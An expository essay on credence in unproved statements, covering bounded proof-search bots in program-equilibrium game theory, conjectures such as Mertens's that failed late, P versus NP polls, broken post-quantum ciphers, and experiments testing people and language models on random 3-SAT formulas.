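Critch's argument relied on assumptions about how much work it takes a theory to check its own proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replaced these assumptions with a specific proof system and checked the results in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines, but Lean's checker verifies every theorem. Critch expected that the work needed to verify a proof of n symbols inside the theory would be proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues prove only that it is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16, which is still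 enough for cooperation at large k.

Nobody knows how large k must be. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two small programs and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. The degree-16 bound helps little, because (log₂ k)^16 stays above k until k is about 3 × 10^32. Running the search becomes impractical at much smaller k, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove theorems about what the programs do instead of running them.

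Critch uses FairBot to criticise causal decision theory. In the example, two FairBots on separate computers print their moves at the same moment. One has found its proof and is about to print "cooperate". Printing "defect" instead would have no effect on the other computer, so a causal theorist would say the program should defect and get 3. Critch answers that no program can get 3 from FairBot. A program that defected at the last moment would have different code, so the opposing FairBot would never have found its proof.

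### What a failed search can prove

FairBot gives up money against programs that cooperate unconditionally, since it could defect and get 3 instead of 2. PrudentBot, also from the 2014 work, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a pure defector. It therefore exploits unconditional cooperators. To cooperate with FairBot, it must prove that FairBot defects against a defector, meaning that FairBot's search for a proof fails. PA can't prove this, because if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything and the search would succeed. PrudentBot therefore has to make this check in a stronger theory that assumes PA is consistent.

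When a search for a proof has a length limit, Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that the search fails if it does, because the search is finite. But that proof may be longer than the limit. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So the search fails and the program defects. "This program defects" is therefore true, and PA can prove it, but only with a proof longer than k symbols.

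The same gap can make FairBot_k defect against a program that cooperates with it. One such program is its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove, in at most k symbols, that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another of the same length, so the two searches succeed or fail together. In either case, one program cooperates and the other defects. FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, so it is the one that defects. Both programs were searching for proofs of true statements, but neither statement has a proof within the limit, whatever k is. This settles a question that Critch and two co-authors left open in 2022.

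It is still unknown whether the bounded PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot_k. For large k, they either both cooperate or both defect, depending on whether a proof that FairBot_k's search fails fits within PrudentBot's limit. Duclaux and colleagues connect such cases to an open problem about consistency. For any particular n, their theory can prove by a finite check that no proof of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction. The shortest proof of this statement must have at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε above 0, but nobody knows whether one with about n symbols always exists. If PrudentBot could find its proof within its limit, the theory would have such short proofs of its own limited consistency. PrudentBot's obstacle with unlimited searches is a statement that PA can't prove at all, whereas with bounded searches PA can prove the statement PrudentBot needs, but perhaps not within k symbols.

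## How unproved beliefs have fared in mathematics and cryptography

Mathematicians hold firm beliefs about many unproved statements, and cryptographers rely on a few of them to protect most of the world's private communication. Later work has settled some of these statements, so we can see whether the beliefs about them were right.

### Patterns that broke late

In 1919, George Pólya compared how many whole numbers have an even number of prime factors with how many have an odd number, counting repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. He found that for every n from 2 to about 1,500, the numbers up to n with an even count never outnumber those with an odd count. *Sign changes in sums of the Liouville function*, by Borwein, Ferguson and Mossinghoff, describes the later work. Others extended the check to 20,000 by 1940, and later to 600,000. In 1958, Haselgrove proved that the pattern fails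 infinitely often, but his proof didn't identify a specific failure. Tanaka showed in 1980 that the first one is at 906,150,257, so the checks up to 600,000 had covered less than 0.1% of the numbers up to that point.

Franz Mertens studied a similar count in 1897, leaving out numbers with a repeated prime factor. Let M(x) be how many of the remaining numbers up to x have an even number of prime factors, minus how many have an odd number. After making a table up to 10,000, Mertens concluded that M(x) very probably always stays between −√x and √x. According to *The Mertens conjecture* (te Riele, 2015), von Sterneck looked at selected values up to five million and thought it "extremely probable" that M(x) stays between −½√x and ½√x once x is above 200. That stronger claim first fails at x = 7,725,038,629.

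Mertens's own bound holds for every x checked, up to 10^14, and between 200 and that limit M(x) never exceeds 0.571√x. But Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985. Nobody has found a specific counterexample, though one is known to exist below e^(1.004 × 10^33), a number with more than 10^32 digits.

The third pattern concerns the number of primes up to x, written π(x), and an estimate of it called the logarithmic integral, li(x), which adds up 1/log t over all t up to x. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that the estimate was always slightly too high as far as he checked, up to three million. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often, but Revers (2025), in *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)*, reports that the estimate remains too high up to 10^19.

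Littlewood's proof did not indicate where π(x) first exceeds li(x). In 1933, Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that this happens below 10^(10^(10^34)). The lowest crossing anyone has established is near 1.4 × 10^316. Bays and Hudson (2000) proved in *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)* that π(x) exceeds li(x) there for at least 10^153 whole numbers. This may not be the first crossing, since their plots also suggested possible crossings near 10^176 and several other points below 10^316.

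### Why the checks were weak evidence

The three patterns broke so late for similar reasons. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, we can divide π(x) − li(x) by √x/log x, and for large x the result is approximately:

−1 − (a sum of waves in log x)

The −1 comes from the squares of primes and keeps π(x) behind. Each wave comes from a zero of the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are distributed. If a zero has height γ, its wave reaches at most about 2/γ and repeats whenever log x grows by 2π/γ. The first zero has height 14.13, so its wave reaches 0.14 and repeats each time x grows by about 56%.

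For π(x) to overtake li(x), the waves must together push the total up by more than 1. Based on the heights te Riele lists, the waves from the first twenty zeros would add only 0.98 even if they all peaked at once. So a crossing needs many waves, all moving at different speeds, to be near their peaks together.

This also shows why an agent that treated the 10^19 checks as independent tests would be far too confident. Neighbouring values of x give almost the same result, and the slowest wave goes through only about 98 cycles between 1 and 10^19.

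The general law that π(x) stays below li(x) is false, but it is still an excellent bet in a single case. *The centre of mass of the primes* (2026) cites a result by Rubinstein and Sarnak that π(x) exceeds li(x) for only 0.00000026 of all x, measured on a logarithmic scale, where 10 to 100 counts as much as 100 to 1,000. The result assumes the Riemann hypothesis and that no exact linear relations connect the heights of the zeta function's zeros.

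### What a better argument had warned

In 1942, when the published checks of Pólya's conjecture had reached only 20,000, Albert Ingham gave a serious reason to doubt both it and Mertens's conjecture. He showed that either conjecture implies that the heights of the zeros satisfy infinitely many exact linear relations, such as one height plus another equalling a third. Nobody knew of any such relation or had a reason to expect one. Without these relations, the waves can line up as closely as we like, and for Mertens's sum their combined size can grow without limit.

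This is the presumption of independence from the discussion of heuristic arguments, used here against a conjecture. Later searches supported it by showing that any linear relation with whole-number coefficients among the first eight heights must have a coefficient above 10^24.

A cruder heuristic, which treats M(x) as a sum of coin flips, would also have predicted that Mertens's conjecture would fail, but his own table contradicted it. About 61% of whole numbers have no repeated prime factor. If each of those added or subtracted 1 at random, M(x) would typically be about 0.78√x in size and would break Mertens's bound at roughly one x in five. The values in his table varied much less than that. Ingham's argument accounted for both the small early values and why larger ones should appear eventually.

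Bernhard Riemann's 1859 work on the prime count had supplied the waves and the bias long before Littlewood's proof. Mathematicians could have used them to see that the pattern might fail, but people still believed it. Someone betting in 1942 from the tables alone would have backed all of these conjectures except the one that Littlewood had already refuted.

Odlyzko and te Riele disproved Mertens's conjecture by searching for a place where 70 of the waves peak almost together. They turned the search into a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and used a 1982 method for finding short steps between grid points. Much of the newest cryptography is secure only if there is no fast way to find very short steps.

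### Polls on P versus NP

The complexity theorist William Gasarch has polled colleagues and others three times on whether P equals NP. Hemaspaandra, in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, introduces the third poll, which Gasarch published in 2019 alongside the earlier figures:

| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Share for P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 87% |
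| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% |

Among people who picked a side, opinion on P ≠ NP hardly changed between the 2002 and 2019 polls. The overall share for P ≠ NP rose from 61% to 88%, but 22 people answered "don't know" in 2002. In 2019 Gasarch used an online form with fixed answers, and everybody picked a side.

He also reports that 99% of the respondents who had thought seriously about the problem chose P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the rest. These figures don't fit the total of 15 votes for P = NP. The serious group would have to be about nine people to give that total, and 1% of nine is less than one person.

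The answers depend heavily on who responds. In 2012 and 2019, people were asked whether flipping coins ever lets programs solve problems in polynomial time that ordinary programs can't. All 13 people who answered in 2012 said no. In 2019, 35% of 94 respondents said yes, but only 2% of the experts did. Gasarch suggests that the 2019 respondents included fewer experts.

A 2019 poll question asked whether people who believed P ≠ NP would switch to P = NP if three respected theorists told them that somebody had settled the problem, but not which way. Many theorists think that a clever algorithm could prove P = NP at any time, while a proof of P ≠ NP is a long way off. Suppose someone is 90% sure that P ≠ NP but thinks a solution this soon is nine times as likely if P = NP. The announcement should then lower their confidence in P ≠ NP to 50%. Gasarch said he would switch, but 72 of the 89 people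 who answered would not. Some of them pointed out that the three theorists were known for believing P ≠ NP, which changes how strongly their announcement supports P = NP.

The polls also asked when someone would settle the question. In 2002, 17 of the 100 respondents named a date before 2020, and all of them were wrong. The group could still have been well calibrated, because an event with a 17% chance usually doesn't happen. The share expecting an answer before 2100 rose from 53% in 2012 to 66% in 2019, which surprised Gasarch because he saw little or no progress in between.

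We would need many recorded forecasts to measure calibration, because a single famous problem isn't enough. Suppose mathematicians give each of 50 conjectures a 90% chance of being true, but only 80% of such conjectures are true. We would expect ten failures instead of five. Chance alone typically changes the number of failures by about two, so 50 independent cases would be enough to make us suspicious.

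### Surprises in 2025 and 2026

Some recent results contradicted what most specialists expected. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best known arrangements were based on a square grid and gave only slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that, for any fixed ε > 0, no arrangement could give more than n^(1+ε) such pairs once n is large enough.

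OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version of the proof, which they had checked themselves, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Noga Alon called the answer surprising. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports Will Sawin's estimate that the new arrangement gains about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. Over twenty doublings, that adds up to only 22%, so experiments with small sets of points would have been unlikely to reveal the gain. Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to earlier work in number theory. As with the primes, the tools were available before anyone used them against the conjecture.

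The Jacobian conjecture fell two months later. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. If the map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how it stretches volume near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map was supposed to reverse it. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) gives the counterexample that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, obtained from its model Claude Fable 5:

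a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. A reader can check this by hand in a few minutes, although mathematicians had worked on the conjecture since 1939.

It is harder to say how confident they had been. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* describes failed proofs by two well-known mathematicians and computer checks of the two-variable case up to degree 100. That case is still open, so the checks weren't wrong, but they gave little evidence about three variables. The article also quotes a 2017 comment on a mathematics forum that, for all anyone knew, a clever undergraduate could write down a counterexample. Nobody seems to have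 polled specialists beforehand as Gasarch did for P versus NP, so we can't score their beliefs.

In 2025, Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl announced a proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Most specialists had already believed the conjecture was true.

### What the user of a cipher bets on

Anyone who encrypts a message is betting that no eavesdropper can read it for as long as it has to stay secret. An eavesdropper can record the message today and try to decrypt it in twenty years, so the bet depends on future algorithms and computers as well as present ones.

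In the 1940s, Claude Shannon proved that one cipher is secure without relying on any unproved mathematical belief. If the key is random, has the same length as the message and is used only once, the encrypted message reveals nothing about the content except its length. But the two parties must first share a secret key as long as all the text they will ever send. Nearly everyone therefore uses short keys, which an eavesdropper with enough time could find by trying them all.

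A cipher's short key works like a certificate because an eavesdropper who guesses it can usually tell that the decrypted text makes sense. If P equals NP, finding the key takes only polynomial time, as checking it does. So a proof that the cipher resists every polynomial-time attack would also prove that P and NP differ, which nobody knows how to prove.

Even P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough to make a cipher secure, because it would mean only that some instances of a problem are hard, and a cipher needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. In Gasarch's 2019 poll, 38 of 108 people thought that a polynomial-time factoring algorithm exists, including about three in ten experts. Peter Shor, who found a fast factoring algorithm for quantum computers in 1994, said he saw no reason why one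 shouldn't exist for ordinary computers.

This doesn't mean that a third of the respondents expect RSA to fail soon, because people might not find the algorithm, or it might be too slow at the key sizes they use.

Cryptographers publish security proofs, but these are conditional. A typical one shows that anyone who can break the cipher can also solve some mathematical problem quickly. This lets many ciphers rely on one well-studied problem, but the user still has to assume that the problem is hard.

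### A broken scheme and a withdrawn attack

Large quantum computers would break RSA, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a public competition for replacements since 2016. One candidate was SIKE, based on a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo. Its secret is a route between two elliptic curves, which are curves whose points can be added together. Finding a route given only the two curves seems hard, even for a quantum computer. But SIKE's users also had to publish where the route sends certain points, so that both parties could work out the same key.

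In July 2022, NIST moved SIKE into a fourth round of evaluation. Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used the extra points to recover the secret. Their program broke the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core, using a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The general problem of finding routes between curves remained unbroken. Here too there had been a partial warning, since Christophe Petit had used the same kind of extra information in 2017 to attack variants with unusual settings.

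In April 2024, Yilei Chen posted a paper claiming a fast quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, closely related to those behind the main systems NIST chose. If correct, the result would have made the assumption behind those systems much less convincing, though it didn't break them directly. Eight days later, Chen announced that one step contained a mistake he couldn't repair. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found the mistake.

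During those eight days, only a small group of specialists could judge the paper. An agent outside that group could reasonably have become much less confident that lattice problems are hard and still kept its systems, since replacing them takes years and checking the paper took about a week. The withdrawal should have restored most of that confidence, although the failure of one attack doesn't show that the problems are hard.

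### Hedging across assumptions

NIST published three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, both rely on lattices. SLH-DSA also produces signatures, but it relies only on hash functions, which scramble data into short strings from which the data is hard to recover. Using this different assumption makes its signatures at least three times as long as the smallest ML-DSA signatures.

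In March 2025, NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM and said it expected to finish the HQC standard in 2027. HQC relies on the difficulty of decoding certain error-correcting codes. It came from the same fourth round as SIKE, and because the backup candidates in that round did not all rely on the same problem, NIST lost little when SIKE failed.

Users can also combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both. Google and Cloudflare did this in 2019, when they tested an early version of SIKE on real internet traffic together with an established elliptic-curve method. Researchers broke SIKE three years later, but that alone did not expose the traffic, because the elliptic-curve method still protected it from ordinary computers.

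Such hedges work best if the assumptions fail independently. Suppose each of two methods has a 5% chance of failing during a secret's lifetime. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. But suppose there is a 1% chance that a single discovery breaks both, and the remaining risks are independent. The chance that both fail is then about 1.2%, nearly five times as high.

ML-KEM and HQC could conceivably fail together, because both depend on the difficulty of solving linear equations when some of them contain errors, although the errors take different forms. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would solve both kinds of equations quickly. SLH-DSA has no comparable structure, so it is a more independent hedge, but it only produces signatures and can't replace ML-KEM.

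### From famous failures to a failure rate

Well-known failures are a poor guide to how often mathematicians are wrong. Writers retell the failures of Pólya's and Mertens's conjectures because they are surprising, but rarely write about conjectures that turned out as their first million cases suggested. Those two failures and the one about the prime count also all depend on the zeros of the same function, so they are closer to one example than to three independent ones.

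Counting every settled conjecture would still give a biased answer, because false ones may be easier to settle. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says that machines are well suited to checking large numbers of polynomials for a counterexample. Suppose 90 of 100 open conjectures are true, and mathematicians prove a tenth of the true ones (nine) and refute half of the false ones (five). About 36% of the settled conjectures will then be false, compared with 10% of the original hundred.

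The bias can also go the other way. A false conjecture may remain unrefuted if its first counterexample is as large as the one to Mertens's conjecture, because nobody will find it by searching.

A list fixed before the results came in is a fairer sample. In July 2020, NIST named 15 candidates for the third round of its competition. By August 2022, researchers had published practical attacks on at least two of them, SIKE and a signature scheme called Rainbow, whose smallest version Ward Beullens broke in a weekend on a laptop. That is a failure rate of at least 13% in about two years, among designs that had survived two rounds of expert review. The rate doesn't carry over directly to the systems NIST later standardised, because it chose them partly for having withstood more scrutiny. It doesn't carry over to obscure ciphers either, because few people try to break them and their flaws can go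 unnoticed for longer.

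## Experiments with people, solvers and language models

In an experiment on judgement, researchers can choose how hard the questions are, find the answers beforehand and set a deadline. Famous conjectures make a poor test because nobody controls which ones get settled. Random 3-SAT formulas suit experiments well because the ratio of clauses to variables largely determines how hard they are.

### The hardness peak

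Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, helped establish that solvers take longest near the threshold of about 4.27 clauses per variable, where random formulas stop being satisfiable. Well below the threshold, solutions are plentiful and a solver soon finds one, while well above it nearly every partial assignment quickly leads to a contradiction. Near the threshold, a solver may set many variables before a wrong early choice leads to a contradiction.

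For *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012) generated 1,000 formulas at each of 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables, using the ratio of clauses to variables at which about half of formulas are satisfiable. Beyond 200 variables, their solver's median running time grew by a factor of about 2.3 with every 25 extra variables, and it reached 10 hours at 600. If that growth continued, a typical formula with 1,000 variables would take about 700 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about 200 more variables in the same time.

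The researchers also had to act on some statements they couldn't verify. Their solver failed to settle 119 of the largest formulas within 10 hours each. They then ran a second program five times on each of these formulas. This program is good at finding solutions but can't prove that none exist. Each run lasted over 100 times as long as the program had needed for any 600-variable formula it solved. It found no solutions, so the researchers counted all 119 formulas as unsatisfiable, and told readers who disagreed with this to ignore the results for the two largest sizes.

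The peak applies to typical formulas. Gent and Walsh (1996) showed that some formulas in the usually easy regions are extremely hard. So an agent can use the ratio to estimate how long a check usually takes, but a particular check may take far longer.

### Predicting satisfiability from cheap features

An agent that knows only that a formula comes from the threshold should have a credence of 0.5 that it is satisfiable. Prompted by a discussion with Uriel Feige, Xu and colleagues tested whether a program could improve on this using 61 features computable in polynomial time. They left out any features whose computation might solve the formula. One of their earlier classifiers had reached 86% accuracy on formulas with 400 variables, but it used some such features.

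Researchers trained 99 decision trees on 60% of the formulas at each size and tested them on the rest. Each tree classified a formula as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and the majority classification was the prediction. Median accuracy was between 68% and 76%, depending on the size, and did not fall as the formulas grew. Trees trained only on 100-variable formulas did about as well on 600-variable formulas.

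Two features accounted for most of this accuracy. The first comes from a relaxed version of the problem, in which each variable can take any value between 0 and 1, "not x" counts as 1 − x, and the three parts of every clause must add up to at least 1. A program finds the values that maximize the total over all clauses, then measures how far each variable is from the nearest whole number. A formula is more likely to be satisfiable if these distances vary a lot between variables. The second feature is how evenly each variable's appearances are split between plain and negated. Formulas with uneven splits are more likely to be satisfiable, since setting a variable to match its more common form satisfies many clauses and makes few harder to satisfy.

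A single tree with just these two features and three possible outcomes was right more than 65% of the time at every size. It was most reliable when the distances varied little and the signs were balanced, where it predicted "unsatisfiable" and was right 70% to 80% of the time. When the distances varied little but the signs were uneven, its prediction of "satisfiable" was no better than a coin flip.

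Xu and colleagues treat the share of trees that vote "satisfiable" as a predicted probability. Near-unanimous votes were almost always right, and evenly split votes were right about half the time. A share of 0.7 means, at best, that about 70% of random formulas with similar features are satisfiable, and a bettor would have to check that on solved examples before using the share as a price. Like the estimates in Kosoy's theory, the share is meaningful only for questions from a known source. The classifier compares each feature with its average over other random formulas of the same size, so its record is little evidence of how well it would do on a formula that somebody designed.

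Such a credence can still be valuable. The earlier bet wins 10 if a formula is satisfiable and loses 10 if it isn't, so it is worth nothing at a credence of 0.5, and a perfect check would make it worth 5. With a classifier that is right 70% of the time in both directions, the agent bets on half the formulas and wins 70% of those bets, so it expects 0.5 × (7 − 3) = 2, which is 40% of the value of a perfect check. For a 550-variable formula, computing the features took about 41 seconds, less than 1% of the median solver time of about two hours that the growth rate above implies.

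The predicted probability that a formula is satisfiable can also help an agent decide whether to run the full check. In *Hierarchical Hardness Models for SAT* (2007), the same three researchers built separate models to predict running time for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, then used that probability to combine them.

Nobody has proved that easily computed features remain predictive on larger formulas. Xu and colleagues conjecture that their three-outcome tree will do better than chance by some fixed margin, however many variables the formula has.

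### People against the clock

Peter Bossaerts, Carsten Murawski, Juan Pablo Franco and colleagues have given people similar problems with time limits. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, recruited 24 people for 3-SAT and 23 for the travelling salesman problem, and compared them with an earlier group who did a knapsack task. All the questions had yes-or-no answers:

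- In 3-SAT, each clause was a light bulb with three switches, and the question was whether some setting of the variables lit every bulb.
- In the travelling salesman problem, the question was whether a route through all the cities on a map could stay within a given length.
- In the knapsack task, it was whether some set of items was worth at least a target amount without exceeding a weight limit.

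| Task | Size | Questions per person | Time limit | Average time used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 5 variables | 64 | 110 seconds | 60 seconds | 87% |
| Travelling salesman | 20 cities | 72 | 40 seconds | 32 seconds | 85% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 72 | 25 seconds | fixed at 25 | 83% |

Half the questions in each task were hard ones from near the threshold, where about half of random questions have the answer "yes", and half were easier ones from well to either side. The 3-SAT formulas had only five variables, which put the threshold at 4.8 clauses per variable. The odds of a correct answer were lower on the hard questions by a factor of about five in 3-SAT, eight in the travelling salesman problem and four in the knapsack task. For 3-SAT, this corresponds to roughly 95% accuracy on the easy formulas and 79% on the hard ones.

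People did worse on satisfiable 3-SAT formulas than on unsatisfiable ones, as we would expect if they guessed sensibly when they ran out of time. Suppose half the formulas are satisfiable, and someone finds a solution 80% of the time when one exists. After a failed search, the probability that a solution exists is 0.1/0.6, or one in six, so they should answer "no". They will then be right about every unsatisfiable formula and wrong about a fifth of the satisfiable ones. In the other two tasks, people were about equally accurate whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no". They must have said "yes" to some questions that had no valid solution, perhaps because a short route or a valuable set of items looked possible.

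Franco and colleagues argue that people didn't just try one combination after another. That would have made all questions with the answer "no" about equally hard, since none has a solution to find. But people did better on these questions when the target was further out of reach, which suggests that they could rule out many combinations at once. In 3-SAT, for example, they might have noticed a few clauses that couldn't all be true together. The evidence is strong in the travelling salesman and knapsack tasks but weaker in 3-SAT.

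### Whether people spent time where it paid

People spent about 16 seconds longer on the hard questions in 3-SAT and 5 seconds longer in the travelling salesman problem. In 3-SAT, however, they spent the most time on formulas well above the threshold, about 8 seconds more than on those near it. They were more accurate on the formulas well above the threshold, but these had 35 clauses instead of 24, so there was more to read.

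Overall, the more time people spent on a question, the less likely they were to get it right. Difficult questions take longer and cause more mistakes, so this doesn't show that the extra time was wasted. To measure how much an extra minute helps, researchers would have to randomly assign different time limits to questions of the same difficulty, which Franco and colleagues did not do.

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, come closer to measuring the value of extra time. They asked 20 people to find the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack, and paid them according to how close their answers were to the maximum value. Each person attempted eight problems twice, with up to four minutes per attempt. People stopped after an average of 172 seconds and found the best set in 37% of attempts, with rates for individual problems ranging from 3% to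 74%. Their answers were still worth 97.4% of the maximum on average, compared with 85.3% for a randomly filled knapsack.

The average gain from further searching soon fell to zero, but people spent most of their time searching after that point. Murawski and Bossaerts regard this as a violation of the economic principle that people should stop when more effort is no longer worthwhile. But the people in the experiment had nothing else to do with their four minutes, and they had seen too few problems to learn when improvements usually stop. They also couldn't easily tell when they had finished, because they could add up the value of a set of items but had to rule out all the other sets to know that it was the best. Those who found the best set often did so quickly but apparently didn't realise it.

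Most people began with the items that had the highest value for their weight. This is a good start, but it often leads to a set that no single swap can improve. On problems where this start was furthest from the best answer, people who replaced several items at a time did better. *Not so smart?* (2023) used the same eight problems to test so-called smart drugs, and found that the drugs increased people's effort but reduced its quality.

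These experiments didn't test whether people know when to decline a bet. In the 3-SAT task, a correct answer earned 0.60 Australian dollars and a wrong one cost nothing, so guessing was always worthwhile. Participants couldn't choose a smaller certain payment or say how sure they were. A version with a safe option would show whether people's willingness to bet matches their accuracy.

### Language models without a solver

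Language models can attempt SAT problems by writing out their reasoning, without running another program. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) gave models formulas with up to 10 variables, presented as restaurant orders. Each variable was a dish, and each clause was a diner who was satisfied if the order included a dish they liked or left out one they disliked. The models had to find an order that satisfied everyone or report that there was none.

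GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on easy formulas, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was more accurate on the hard formulas than the others were on the easy ones. Its written reasoning often backtracked after a contradiction, as a solver does. But it sometimes lost track of a clause, or concluded that a formula was unsatisfiable before trying every branch. Like the people in the 3-SAT experiment, R1 wrote at length even about formulas well above the threshold. Hazra and colleagues attribute this to R1 repeatedly trying new approaches before concluding that there was no solution.

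In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested 12 models on larger formulas. One experiment used 320 random formulas with 75 variables at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the ratio, so they scored very well at 3.5, where nearly every formula is satisfiable, and close to zero at 5 and above. Only GPT-5 became steadily less likely to answer "satisfiable" as the ratio rose, though the change was much more gradual than it should have been. OpenAI's o1 leaned more towards "unsatisfiable" than the others, which lowered its accuracy at the low ratios.

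An agent could have avoided this bias without solving any formulas. At 5.5 clauses per variable, the expected number of solutions is 2^75 × (7/8)^412, or about 0.05, so always answering "unsatisfiable" would have been right at least 95% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues asked for a value for each variable with every answer of "satisfiable", so false claims of satisfiability are easy to catch. A model with the opposite bias, towards "unsatisfiable", would be harder to correct, because an unsatisfiable formula may have no short proof that it is unsatisfiable.

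### Pairs of nearly identical formulas

Zhang and colleagues also tested models on pairs of formulas, so that a model couldn't score well by always giving the same answer. They made each pair by taking an unsatisfiable formula and changing one part of a clause, or removing a clause, to make it satisfiable. A model scored a point only if it was right about both formulas. Always answering "satisfiable" is right half the time but scores 0, and answering at random scores 25% on average.

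GPT-5 scored 79% on formulas with 25 variables. At 50 variables it scored 35%, and only about a fifth of its runs finished before the time limit. Models without special training in reasoning mostly scored below 20% on formulas with 25 or more variables, which is worse than flipping a coin. Newer models have come out since, so we can't tell from these scores where current models fail.

The pair test measures whether a model can solve formulas, which is different from having sensible credences. Zhang and colleagues kept only unsatisfiable formulas with at most 4 clauses per variable as starting points. Large random formulas at these ratios are nearly always satisfiable, so an agent that knew only the ratio would sensibly bet on "satisfiable" and get one formula in each pair wrong. Even the classifier of Xu and colleagues would probably do badly, because a single edit hardly changes a formula's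 features. An agent that can't tell the two formulas apart should give them similar credences, but yes-or-no scoring doesn't reward that.

Zhang and colleagues also tested something close to coherence, which requires the same credence in equivalent statements. They turned each formula into an equivalent question about whether a limited number of points in a network can touch every link. Across all the models, the answers to the two versions matched 75% of the time. When they differed, the answer about the formula was right 73% of the time. GPT-5 scored 79% on the 25-variable pairs as formulas but about 27% on the network version. Matching answers alone don't show skill, since a model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent.

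Neither study had the models report their confidence, so we can't tell whether their credences were calibrated. A model that answers "satisfiable" every time could be giving that answer a probability of 51% or 99%, and a bettor would treat those two cases very differently.

### Language models with a solver

A model that can run a solver has a much easier task. Hazra and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, translate the restaurant problems into formulas and pass them to a solver called MiniSat. Its accuracy was nearly 100% at every ratio, including those near the threshold, and much lower without the solver. All the problems followed a fixed template, so the translation was simple. With a loosely worded problem, the model could give the solver the wrong formula, and the solver would then correctly solve a different problem from the one posed.

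A solver also only raises the formula size at which checking becomes impractical. With 10 variables there are 1,024 assignments, which a computer can check in a moment. The solver that Xu and colleagues used would typically take 10 hours on a 600-variable threshold formula. A model that had to answer within a minute would need a quick estimate like the one from their classifier.

### The need for an answer key

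Researchers need to know the right answer to mark a response, and they usually get it by running a solver. This limits them to questions that someone can already settle. The people in these studies were given formulas with only 32 possible assignments, and even the largest formulas given to language models were small for a modern solver.

Researchers could use much harder questions if they built in the answers, for example by hiding a solution in a formula or multiplying two large primes. As we saw earlier, a simple way of hiding a solution makes some signs more common than others, so an agent might detect that a formula was built this way without solving it. None of these experiments used such questions. Their random formulas also lack the structure of many practical problems, and Franco and colleagues leave open whether their measure of hardness applies to everyday problems.

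More time would have settled every question in these experiments. Independent sentences, which a given theory can neither prove nor refute, are harder to test. Researchers could ask people or models to bet on whether a particular machine halts when Peano arithmetic can't decide the question, but they would need a stronger theory to score the bets. If no accepted theory decides it, they could still check whether an agent's credences are coherent, but not whether they are accurate.
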